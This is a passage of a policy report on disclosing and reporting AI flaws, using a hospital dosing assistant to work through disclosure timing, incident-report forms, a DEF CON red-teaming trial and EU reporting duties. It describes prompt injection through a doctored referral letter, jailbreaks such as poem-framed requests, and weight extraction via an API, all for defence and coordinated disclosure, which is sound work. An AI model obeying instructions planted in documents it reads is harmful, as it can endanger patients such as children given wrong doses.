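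Aitel's distinction matters a lot for AI. If developer A runs its model only on its own servers, outsiders have to send their experiments to A, which can notice and block them. If A has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can experiment in private. The outsider with the doctored letter cannot see the pharmacist's screen at hospital C, so they learn little from each failure. But if they can get a trial account with B, they can perfect the letter before sending it.

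Barry Fitzgerald, another member of the list, objected that the military and open-source positions are not really opposites. He argued that free-software advocates want disclosure to people who receive a program, and that someone who writes a program and never distributes it owes nobody an explanation. Swire replied in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004) that the critique was thoughtful and deserved more consideration. Fitzgerald's principle would give hospital C a strong claim to know about flaws in the assistant it uses, whatever the public may know.

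Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, liked Swire's paper but thought it underestimated how hard it is to judge what attackers learn. A defender who assumes that attackers need weeks to work something out may be badly wrong. Shostack added that information about flaws moves through public, restricted and underground markets, and that nobody outside the underground market knows how efficient it is. Swire conceded that if attackers need only good-enough information, there is less reason to withhold it.

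Aitel's remaining complaint was that nobody could test the model. Shostack called it semi-mathematical because its variables can only be high or low. That is enough to distinguish tonight's roster from the hospital's address, but not enough for B to decide whether to announce a flaw today or in June.

### Labels for sharing with some people

Many security teams handle Swire's information-sharing case with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass something on. Stikvoort (2009), in *ISTLP*, credits an early version to NISCC, a British government body. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, published a standard version in 2016 and revised it in 2022. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) explains the current labels:

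| Label | Who may have the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | A tester shows three of B's engineers the exact wording of a malicious letter |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | B's engineers receive the list of affected versions |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | A hospital's security contractor tells the hospital to switch off letter reading |
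| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | A sharing centre tells hospital security teams what to look for in their logs |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | C advises all hospitals to require a unit on every weight |

The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share more widely has to ask the sender. The labels are not legally binding and do not override laws on disclosure. Recipients may use restricted information to protect other organisations without showing it to them. B could therefore receive an AMBER+STRICT warning and block the malicious letters at every hospital without explaining why.

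TLP works less well for safety staff because security teams designed it for each other. "Clients" means people who receive cybersecurity services, so a hospital that only buys a dosing assistant may not be one. If the sender of a GREEN message does not define the community, recipients should assume it is the cybersecurity community, which leaves out the pharmacist. An organisation that receives an AMBER warning may not forward it to its own suppliers without permission. Read strictly, this rule could stop hospital C from telling B about a flaw in B's assistant.

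The sender can prevent all this by adding a caveat, such as "recipients may share this with patient-safety staff and with the supplier of the affected product". Anyone who reports a problem with an AI system should probably add one routinely, since it is often unclear at first whether the problem concerns safety or security. A caveat doesn't settle who should coordinate the repair when several developers share the fault.

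### A sum for choosing the date

The harm from a flaw depends on how much damage it does each week and how many weeks it stays open. Nizovtsev and Thursby credit the security writer Bruce Schneier with the term "window of exposure" for this idea. It leads to a simple rule. Let

- h be the accidental harm per week,
- a be the extra harm per week once attackers know about the flaw,
- q be the chance that attackers already know,
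- T_s be the number of weeks to a fix if the finder keeps the flaw secret, and
- T_d be the number of weeks to a fix if the finder discloses it.

Disclosure does less harm if

(h + a) × T_d < (h + q × a) × T_s.

On the left, where the flaw is disclosed, attackers certainly know about it, but it may not last as long. On the right, where it is kept secret, accidents continue for the whole secret period, and attackers cause further harm only if they have found the flaw themselves.

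Suppose 70 hospitals use B's assistant, each has 1.5 accidental overdoses a year, and the missing unit causes half of them. That is about one overdose a week from the missing unit, so h = 1. Suppose also that attackers who knew about the flaw would cause 6 more a week, which would take 120 attempts a week if 1 in 20 succeeds. B would need eight weeks to change the software quietly, but if B told everyone, the hospitals would correct their own forms in two weeks. Disclosure would then lead to (1 + 6) × 2 = 14 overdoses, and secrecy to (1 + 6q) × 8 = 8 + 48q. Disclosure is better when q is more than 1 in 8.

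If there is no possible attacker, a is zero, and disclosure is always the better choice if it speeds up the fix at all. Safety engineers are usually in this situation. If disclosure does not speed up the fix, T_d equals T_s and disclosure has no security benefit, though secrecy has none either if attackers already know. So safety and security engineers can use the same rule and still give opposite advice, because they are used to different values of a.

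The hardest number to estimate is q, and it rises while B waits. If attackers start with no knowledge and have a 2 per cent chance of finding the flaw each week, q averages about 8 per cent over the eight weeks, and secrecy is the better choice. If better tools raise the weekly chance to 4 per cent, the average is about 15 per cent, and disclosure is better. The post *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same* warns that security staff cannot weigh disclosure without information about what attackers can do. The rule doesn't supply that information, but it shows how much the decision depends on it.

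B could also tell only the 70 hospitals. Suppose q is 5 per cent, so that secrecy leads to an expected 1.3 × 8 = 10.4 overdoses. A restricted warning gets the forms corrected in three weeks, because some hospitals are slow to read it, and leaks raise the chance of attackers knowing to 30 per cent. The expected number of overdoses is then (1 + 6 × 0.3) × 3 = 8.4, which is lower than with either secrecy or full publication. It would still be lower than with secrecy if the chance of attackers knowing rose to 41 per cent. A restricted warning can therefore be worth sending even when the sender expects it to leak.

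These sums leave out some things that matter. A family whose child received an overdose has a claim to know what happened, whatever the value of q.

### Flaws that no patch removes

The rule assumes that a fix eventually ends the harm, but some AI flaws have no complete fix. B can train the assistant to ignore instructions in referral letters, yet a differently worded letter may still get through, and nobody can test every wording. If A has published its model's weights, it can release a better version but cannot recall the old copies. In such cases T_s and T_d never end, so comparing them is pointless.

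What disclosure can still do is help users protect themselves. Let m be the share of the weekly harm that their precautions prevent. Once those precautions are in place, disclosure is better if

(1 − m) × (h + a) < h + q × a.

With h = 1, a = 6 and q = 0.125, secrecy leads to 1.75 overdoses a week and disclosure without precautions leads to 7. Disclosure therefore does less harm than secrecy only if the precautions prevent more than 75 per cent of those overdoses. Having a person read the letters instead of the assistant might prevent that many, but a general warning to be careful would not.

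The case for disclosing a permanent flaw grows stronger over time, because attackers have as long as they need to find it. If they have a 2 per cent chance of finding it each week, q reaches about 65 per cent after a year. Precautions then need to prevent only about 30 per cent of the harm to justify disclosure. Keeping such a flaw secret is useful mainly because it allows time to prepare the precautions, so B should set a date for the announcement even though it has no patch to wait for.

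B can also disclose selectively. Hospitals need to know that the assistant may obey text in a letter and that they should stop it reading letters from unknown senders, but they don't need an example of a letter that works. If withholding the wording cuts the attackers' extra harm from 6 a week to 2, precautions have to prevent only 42 per cent of the harm at the original value of q, instead of 75 per cent. The 9/11 Commission similarly advised separating information from sources and methods. Selective disclosure works less well for a jailbreak that anyone can guess from a one-line description.

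### What AI-found flaws show about delay

Finding software flaws used to take skilled people a long time. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting such flaws. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. The results can be used to check some of the rule's assumptions.

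Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the open-source flaws. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the figures for 22 May, which provide a baseline:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week, and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived. Recent reports account for only some of it. If all 629 patches had gone to flaws on the May list, 967 of those 1,596 flaws, or 61 per cent, would still have had no known patch more than five months later, well past the usual 90 days.

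By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94 per cent of those to be real. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers without that review. The remaining candidates, about 28,000, had apparently been neither reviewed nor reported.

Some of these flaws may not matter. VulnCheck, a security company, found more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones in Anthropic's public ledger and doubted an earlier claim that 91 per cent of the findings were real. Of five findings examined by the maintainer of curl, a widely used program, only one was a genuine vulnerability. Anthropic counts a bug as real even if its maintainer is unlikely to fix it, so part of the backlog may never need a patch. Duplicates also provide evidence about q, because where a duplicate means that somebody else had already reported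 the flaw, an attacker might have found it too.

The ledger lets Anthropic disclose that a flaw exists without disclosing the flaw. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a long string computed from the details. Nobody can practically work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic releases them, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Its dates are weaker evidence than its hashes, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day an entry appeared.

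Large companies have coped better than the volunteers. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 firms in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms that could not join. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures of flaws, adding about 36 per firm each month. The median time between reserving a public identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. Vendors fixed flaws reported by outsiders about as quickly as before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent.

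Mosk's comparison is limited because Anthropic chose the firms and Chinese firms disclose flaws under different rules. Compared with 26 large firms from outside China, the increase was only about 40 per cent, over a shorter period. The study also covers only disclosed flaws. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, while the extra disclosures came to about 470 a month, so the companies may have a backlog of undisclosed flaws too.

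The time to publication can serve as an estimate of T_s. Most software flaws of this kind do little harm by accident, so h is close to zero and disclosure is better only if q exceeds T_d/T_s. Anthropic reported in May that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. If publishing a flaw at once would get it patched in the same time, T_d is 14 days, and the threshold for q was 14/75, or 19 per cent, before Glasswing and 14/22, or 64 per cent, afterwards. Quicker private repairs therefore weaken the case for early publication. The true secret period may be longer than this estimate, though, because a vendor can wait until a fix is ready before reserving an identifier.

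There is some evidence that q was below even the lower threshold. Before Glasswing, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and that figure includes attacks that began only after publication. If attackers secretly knew about ten times as many, q would still be only 14 per cent. But finding flaws was slow for attackers too back then, and q should rise as models like Mythos spread.

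The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month then fell by about two thirds, mainly because fewer were already under attack when the firms disclosed them. Mosk suggests that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share may have fallen only because the firms disclosed many more flaws that no attacker was going to use. An older paper, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, raised a similar doubt. It could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at the same rate for years, in which case removing some of them does little to improve it. Mosk's results are encouraging, but they do not settle that argument or show that publishing unpatched flaws is safe, since vendors usually publish a flaw together with its fix.

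The argument that disclosure speeds up fixes is weak when the maintainers are volunteers. Some volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, its staff now consider how many reports a maintainer already has before contacting them.

Suppose a maintainer has ten flaws to fix, one at a time, and each takes two weeks. The average wait is 11 weeks. Publishing one flaw moves it to the front of the queue, so its wait falls to two weeks. Each flaw it overtakes is then fixed two weeks later. Publishing all ten leaves the average at 11 weeks and tells attackers about every one. A finder who applies the rule to each flaw separately could decide to publish them all and be wrong about nearly every T_d.

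A 90-day deadline works against a vendor that is stalling, but it doesn't give an overworked volunteer more time to write a patch. Finders with large budgets could reduce the maintainer's backlog by sending a tested patch with each report, or by paying someone the maintainer trusts to write one. Where no patch is likely for months, the precautions users can take matter more. Telling them which feature to switch off may protect them without revealing to attackers exactly where the flaw is.

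## Writing a report that both communities can use

When the pharmacist at hospital C catches the suggestion of 660 milligrams, the quickest report to integrator B is one line: "Assistant suggested double the dose." From that line, B's safety staff couldn't tell whether anyone was hurt or how often the error happens, and its security staff couldn't tell whether an outsider could cause it again. A report that serves both groups takes about a page, and standard forms already cover most of it.

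### The OECD's 29 fields

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out what the OECD thinks a report should contain. They collected 88 candidate fields from two of the OECD's own AI projects, its portal for product recalls and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms. They kept 10 fields that appeared in at least three of these four sources and added 19 others that they considered essential. Hospital C might fill in the resulting eight groups like this:

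| Group and number of fields | Hospital C's main answers |
|---|---|
| Incident metadata (9) | *Weight without a unit led to 2.2 times the correct dose.* A child weighs 20 kg. The record said "44" and the assistant suggested 660 mg instead of 300 mg. Contributing factor: human error. Reporter: a pharmacist who uses the system. Product: B's assistant, version 3.1. Attached: log extract without the child's name |
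| Harm details (4) | Serious hazard; physical harm possible; nobody injured |
| People and planet (3) | Children; the principle at stake is safety |
| Economic context (4) | Healthcare; in use at 70 hospitals |
| Data and input (1) | No known link to training data |
| AI model (3) | Link to developer A's model unknown |
| Task and output (2) | Suggests doses; a pharmacist decides |
| Other information (3) | Hospital now requires a unit on every weight. Steps to reproduce: in the restricted part |

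Only seven fields are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's relation to the event, the reporter's details, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. The product's name and the date are optional, so people who don't know them can still report. But B can do little with a report that doesn't identify the version. Perset and colleagues let anyone who adopts the framework make more fields mandatory, and a hospital should require both the product's name and the date.

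The framework describes harm well but describes intent much less well. One option for the AI system's relation to the event is "overreliance and intentional misuse", which covers both a pharmacist who trusts the screen too much and a criminal who misuses the system on purpose. A separate checkbox covers use in an "unintended/wrongful way", which again combines mistakes with malice. A reporter can explain which it was in the space beside the box, but a researcher who only counts ticked boxes will miss the explanation.

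### What security staff still need

The OECD post on safety and security gives the example of a facial recognition system that fails to recognise people with certain features as human. A report on this failure should describe who was harmed and how. But people might also deliberately alter their faces to avoid detection by a home security camera that uses the same technology. The OECD framework has no fields for what security staff would need to know in that case, just as it has none for the traffic camera that misread a pedestrian's shirt.

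Security forms have the opposite problem. As the post points out, a lettuce leaf can kill someone without anybody attacking the food supply. A food inspector given a form mostly about the attacker would have to leave most of it blank, and might have little room to describe the farm.

*Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) makes a fuller case for dedicated security reports. Of the nine collections of AI incidents it examined in June 2024, only one, with 32 entries, focused on AI security. Most of the others relied on public sources such as news stories and research papers. The paper recommends that reports describe the AI system, the incident and its implications, including the system's intended purpose, its suppliers and the security measures already in place. It also recommends that some reports contain enough detail for a reader to reproduce the incident. One obstacle it acknowledges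 is that a model's weights and design can affect its vulnerabilities but may also be trade secrets.

They also note a difference from CVE, the standard public list of software vulnerabilities, which catalogues weaknesses found in actual products. With AI, the general weakness is often well known, but nobody knows whether attackers are exploiting it. For example, every security researcher knows that language models may obey text planted in a document. It is more useful to ask whether attackers know that B's assistant reads referral letters.

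Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident as an event that actually or potentially affects a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability and that leads to harm. They say they also want to include vulnerabilities and the results of test attacks, but these may not have harmed anyone. Replacing "leads to" with "could lead to" would fix the definition, and would let hospital C report a doctored letter that the pharmacist caught.

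For the missing unit, the hospital's security extension might look like this:

| What security staff need | Answer |
|---|---|
| The weakness | The assistant treats a bare number as kilograms, although B's instructions tell it to ask for the unit |
| How easily someone could exploit it | Anyone with a login that can edit weights could do it, without technical skill. The assistant failed to ask in 180 of 200 test records. The pharmacist would still have to miss the error |
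| How widely people know of it | Six people at C and four at B; no public mention found by 3 June |
| Which products share the component | The same record reader is in B's infusion-pump software. Nobody has tested other products that use A's model |
| Signs of an attack | None. The edit history shows that a nurse entered the number without a unit |

The pharmacist can't complete this part alone. A tester has to measure the failure rate, and only B knows where else it uses the record reader. Each answer should therefore include a name and a date, especially the answer about who knows about the problem, because a single social media post can make it wrong.

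### An extension or a separate process

The OECD post proposes two remedies. One is to extend the common form with security fields that appear only when relevant. The other is to flag security incidents and handle them in a separate process, using a compatible format so that staff can transfer cases.

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has started on the extension. Its *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Global Framework* (2026) reports that drafting revealed a "basic bifurcation" between the information needs of AI safety and AI security. ETSI plans a "security container" to go with a common one. The *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Common Container* (2026) turns the OECD's 29 fields into a format that software can read. It needs some proofreading, since the list of severities contains "incident" twice and omits "disaster", and the software version's description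 of the field for steps to reproduce refers to actions taken in response.

*Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), written by staff at the software company Red Hat, favours something closer to the separate process. It recommends distinct but parallel structures for AI safety and AI security. Security problems call for specialists in fields such as network security and attacks on machine learning, while safety problems may also need ethicists, policymakers and the public. But the paper puts both structures within one risk-management programme, and warns that managing safety and security separately would leave some risks unidentified.

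A separate process makes it easier to keep attack details private, but somebody has to choose a process at the start. Only about 3 per cent of wrong doses at hospital C come from attacks, so a pharmacist would reasonably choose the safety process almost every time, and most doctored letters would end up there too.

An extension avoids this if the extra fields appear whenever someone could have caused the event deliberately, whether or not anyone did. The pharmacist can often judge on the first day whether that was possible. The hospital could then collect everything on one form and store the security answers in a restricted file under the same case number. Combining the two remedies seems better than using either alone, although somebody has to keep the two files consistent.

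An international standard based on the OECD framework is also being developed. In *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, Garris describes a working draft with 36 fields and a target date of October 2027. The draft covers the AI system and the harm, and its definition of an incident includes near misses. Garris presents it as a complement to schemes such as CVE and the FDA's forms for medical devices. The draft does not specify who must report, when, or to whom.

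### The 2024 trial at DEF CON

In August 2024, hackers and AI researchers tried a shared way of reporting at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 from a prize fund of $10,000. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes what the judges learned.

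The organisers borrowed the idea of a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who find security flaws. But participants had to show that OLMo's behaviour contradicted its model card, a document describing what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers had deliberately filled the card with claims that no model could live up to. Judges considered whether each problem was important, supported by the evidence and inconsistent with the card.

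Many participants at DEF CON submitted a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer. Security researchers call this a *proof of concept*, and it is often enough for ordinary software, where one input that gets a stranger past a login page shows that the page is broken. But relying on a single prompt was the most common reason for rejection, because everyone already knew that some prompts get past a language model's safeguards. The judges wanted evidence of a *systematic flaw*, meaning that the model fails across a class of inputs in a way its documentation doesn't lead users to expect.

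Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a model card says that the model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests. Someone who tries 100 requests should expect one to succeed even if the card is exactly right, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A report of that success alone is not evidence against the card. But suppose the participant suspects that requests written as poems are more likely to succeed, writes 100 new ones, and 10 succeed. If the model also refused poems 99 per cent of the time, the chance of 10 or more successes would be less than one in ten million. The model might still refuse 99 per cent of requests overall, but users would want to know that it refuses poems less often.

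The judges' rule suits a test of documentation, but it understates the danger from an attacker, who needs only one prompt that works reliably. A report on the doctored referral letter should therefore give two rates. The first is how often the same letter works when the tester sends it again, which indicates the immediate danger. The second is how often newly worded letters of the same kind work, which B can use to judge whether blocking one wording would help much.

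During the first day, the judges introduced two bounties, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw. The small payments kept people interested, but jailbreaks are easy to mass-produce. If a jailbreak takes ten minutes and a systematic demonstration takes five hours, the small bounty pays $300 an hour and the large one pays $100. At the end of that day, the judges stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks.

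One participant, whom McGregor and colleagues call the "security engineer", began with single-prompt jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges rejected them. He benefited from the $50 tier and was frustrated again when it closed to jailbreaks. After several conversations with the judges, he produced systematic demonstrations, and he left with $2,350, including two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the greatest body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he needed both the early payments and the stricter rule. His experience alone can't establish that, but it shows that someone with security habits can learn within two days to produce the evidence a safety team wants.

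The "policy researcher" didn't need to attack anything, because the model card was so broad that it seemed to endorse legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, including errors and fabrications. Another document from the Allen Institute ruled out this use, but the participants hadn't seen it. The judges changed the card to exclude legal advice. The concern was real, since lawyers had already filed court briefs citing cases that chatbots had made up.

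A new sentence in a model card doesn't stop the model from giving legal advice, so it protects only people who read the card and follow it. McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers also list the uses they support, as safety engineers do when they argue that a system is safe for a particular purpose. B could state that its assistant calculates doses only from weights that include units. A tester could check that claim much more easily than a promise to "support safe dosing".

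### FLARE-AI

The judges at DEF CON could explain in person what they wanted, but most people who report a flaw have only a form to guide them. FLARE-AI, an open-source web form that Longpre and colleagues introduced in June 2026, is designed to collect safety and security information without showing every question to everyone.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops the report and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. The other two answers determine which later questions appear and sort reports into four types: real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards.

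The question about bad intent is well chosen because the pharmacist can answer it without knowing whether there was an attack. But the answer depends on the reporter's imagination. A pharmacist who doesn't realise that someone could delete a unit on purpose would answer no, even if a colleague would answer yes about the same event, so B's staff should be able to change the classification.

FLARE-AI has 6 required fields and up to 30 in total. Among the 12 existing systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, the total ranges from 7 on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on a form from the research organisation MITRE. By their own count, FLARE-AI covers 22 categories of information and the OECD framework covers 21, so FLARE-AI improves on the OECD framework mostly in how it selects its questions.

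The FLARE-AI form also collects details that recipients often lack. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a model's name isn't enough, because people can reach the same model through the developer's website, its programming interface or another company's product. Recipients also wanted to know whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, but only two of the existing forms collect this. A sample FLARE-AI report describes how a researcher extracted part of the weights of OpenAI models through the programming interface. It records the access an attacker would need, how the researcher found the flaw and when the researcher plans to disclose it. The form can save the report as a machine-readable file and send it to several organisations.

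Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. During the consultation, security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They encountered unclear terms, fields with no "unknown" option and no place to explain an uploaded file, and the designers fixed these problems. In response to other comments, the designers added separate ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society, because a model that flatters its users may do little damage to each one but a lot across millions. They also renamed "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", since the old label seemed to imply the reporter had done something wrong.

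These sessions are good evidence that the form became easier to use. They don't show whether more people will report flaws or whether developers will respond sooner, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research. An easy first measure would be how many reports developers have to send back with questions.

### Faults that make reports hard to use

Even reports written on a good form often leave out what the system was supposed to do. The omission usually becomes apparent when the developer replies that the behaviour is normal. If the pharmacist writes only that the assistant didn't ask for a unit, B could answer that hospitals should enter weights in kilograms. Quoting B's own instruction to ask for missing units prevents that argument. If there is no such instruction, the reporter should say what a reasonable user would expect, because a flaw can also violate an unstated policy.

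Blaming the wrong component is a harder mistake to notice. At DEF CON, OLMo ran with WildGuard, a second model meant to catch harmful requests. The organisers had connected the two so that a warning from WildGuard only prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, which didn't guarantee a refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, but participants couldn't see how the models were connected, so they could reasonably have blamed either model when part of the fault lay in the connection. The mistake typically shows when the developer repairs the component named in the report and the failure continues.

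Forms can encourage reporters to guess at causes. The OECD framework has fields for whether the training data or the model contributed to the incident, but academics consulted about FLARE-AI doubted that outsiders could know this about a closed system. Hospital C should record what it saw separately from what it suspects. B can then test the suspicion by giving the same bare number to A's model alone, outside the assistant. If the output includes a request for the unit, B should check its own software first.

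Developers often close a report as impossible to reproduce when it gives no failure rate. If a flaw appears 1 time in 10, a developer who tries five times has a 59 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The report should state how many times the tester tried, how many attempts failed and how the tester chose the inputs. The DEF CON software logged every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide their unsuccessful attempts, but spot checks still found claims that didn't match the data.

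The same care is needed after a repair. If B's new version handles 200 test records without error, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, because a system with that rate would pass all 200 about 1 time in 20.

The most dangerous mistake is to put working attack details where anyone can read them. The steps for reproducing an accident caused by a missing unit can also be used to cause one deliberately, so hospital C moved them to the restricted part. Attachments need checking too, because the OECD framework requires supporting material and a conscientious pharmacist might attach the whole doctored letter. The hospital could attach a redacted copy to the common form and give the original only to B's engineers.

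FLARE-AI is designed to give incident databases only the public information and developers the full technical details. But its linked-data file also contains a complete copy of the original report, so removing the details of an attack from the visible page may not be enough. Someone who edits the file by hand before publishing it has to delete them from that copy too.

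## Passing reports along the value chain

Hospital C bought its dosing assistant from integrator B, so it would naturally report the missing unit to B. However, 69 other hospitals use the same assistant, and developer A's model may also treat numbers without units as kilograms in other companies' products. Some children may already have received the wrong dose. C doesn't know most of the people and organizations that may be affected, and B knows only its own customers.

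### Who can do what about the missing unit

Suppose B follows up C's report by testing A's model outside the assistant. Given the number 44 without a unit, the model treats it as kilograms in 120 of 200 tries, compared with 180 of 200 for the whole assistant. B's software makes the error more common, but the model also makes it without that software, so A has something to fix as well.

| Recipient | What only it can do | What it needs to know |
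|---|---|---|
| B | Change how the assistant reads records, and contact all 70 hospitals | The version, the failure rate, a log extract without the child's name, and B's own instruction to ask for a unit |
| A | Retrain the model, and contact the other companies that build on it | A short test that produces the error in the model alone, and how often it does so |
| Other integrators and rival developers | Test and repair their own products | The same test, the correct answer, and the kinds of product at risk |
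| The other 69 hospitals | Require a unit on their own forms, and search their own records | The affected versions, the precaution to take now, and how to find past cases |
| Patients and families | Seek treatment, and correct the record | What happened, what symptoms to watch for, and whom to call |

A's other customers might include a company whose software calculates doses for dogs. That company needs the test, but it doesn't need to know that a hospital found the flaw or that B was involved. Rival developers should run the test too. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one general-purpose system often appears in similar systems.

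The other hospitals can act before anyone repairs the software. At C's rates, a search of one year's records at each hospital would find about 37 wrong suggestions caused by bare weights. A pharmacist could check these in a day or two. Across all 70 hospitals, about 50 of the wrong doses would have reached a child. Only the hospitals know these children's names, so A and B cannot warn the families. The families may also have evidence that nobody else has, for example that a child slept for two days after taking the drug.

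The time a report takes to reach its last recipient depends mostly on whether each company finishes investigating before it tells the next. A report from C must pass through B, A and the dog-software company to reach a veterinary clinic. If all four spend three weeks investigating first, the clinic hears after 12 weeks. If each sends a preliminary notice within two days and investigates afterwards, the clinic hears within eight days. Some preliminary notices will be wrong, so each should carry a case number that lets companies send corrections along the same route.

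### What laws and contracts require

If C were in the European Union, two laws adopted in 2024 would cover parts of this route. Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses an AI system is a deployer, and the company that puts the system on the market is a provider. The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical ones.

Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must stop using it and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, the deployer must tell the provider immediately, before anyone else. The overdose was caught and hurt nobody, so C would probably have to report it as a risk.

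Article 20 requires a provider that finds its system in breach of the Act to correct or withdraw it and to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs to comply. It exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give integrators up-to-date documentation of what a model can and cannot do.

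None of these articles expressly requires A to warn the dog-software company about a particular flaw that B has found, or anyone to tell rival developers. The duties may start later than first planned. Under the original timetable, most high-risk duties would apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the first group to as late as December 2027 and the second to as late as August 2028, so a company should check which timetable is in force before relying on these duties.

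The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital components, is more specific about upstream reporting. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, even if the component is open source. If the manufacturer has developed a fix, it must share that too. As adopted, the Act applies this duty from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers' duty to tell affected users about severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting applies from 11 September 2026.

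That Act excludes medical devices covered by the EU's device rules, so it might not apply to the assistant. It also defines a vulnerability as something a cyber threat can exploit, so the missing unit would qualify only because somebody could delete a unit on purpose. If nobody could, B would have no duty under this Act to tell A.

Patients may have a clearer right to be told when someone steals their records than when software miscalculates their dose. EU data protection law requires a company that handles records for a hospital to report a personal data breach to the hospital without undue delay, and the hospital must tell patients if the risk to them is high. A duty to tell patients about a harmful dose has to come from health law, such as hospitals' duty of candour in England.

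Contracts can fill some of these gaps. C could require B to tell it within two working days about any flaw that might produce a wrong dose, whoever found it. The same clause could name a staffed telephone number and let C pass safety information to A, other hospitals and patients. A single hospital is unlikely to change A's standard terms, but B, or 70 hospitals negotiating together, might succeed.

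### What AI vendors accept from outsiders

A parent or an independent researcher has no contract with B and depends on whatever channel B offers the public. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how many AI companies offer such a channel. They took 264 companies from nine lists of AI products by the market research firm Gartner. They searched for disclosure policies on the companies' websites, on platforms that host bug bounties, and in security.txt files, which show where to report a weakness, and found 168 policies. To check their classifications, two researchers separately coded the same 100 passages, and they agreed closely.

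Of the 264 companies, 96 (36 per cent) had no public reporting channel. Another 40 per cent paid for valid reports, 16 per cent accepted them without paying, and 8 per cent gave little more than an address. Only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned AI problems. Among companies that provide models, 48 per cent mentioned AI and only 8 per cent lacked a channel.

Having a channel doesn't mean that a company will accept the report. Among the policies that mentioned each kind of problem, Piao and colleagues counted how many treated it as eligible:

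| Problem | Policies that accepted it |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 of 9 |
| Prompt injection, as in the doctored letter | 10 of 14 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 of 22 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 of 11 |
| Hallucination, or made-up output | 1 of 7 |

These counts are small, but they suggest that companies would be more likely to accept a report of a doctored letter than one of a missing unit, which looks most like harmful output. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Amazon excluded problems such as hallucination because it saw "no clear application security impact" in them. Those reasons make sense for a programme that pays people to find break-ins, but less so for the assistant, because the person at risk is a child, not the pharmacist using it. Google has a separate channel for abuse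 reports, which seems better than excluding them.

The 36 per cent figure probably overstates the difficulty for C, because a paying customer usually has a support line even if the public has no channel. It may understate the difficulty for outsiders, since Gartner's lists feature companies that buyers have heard of. The study also covers only what companies published up to August 2025, so it doesn't measure how quickly anyone reads a report.

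### How notice failed in Australia

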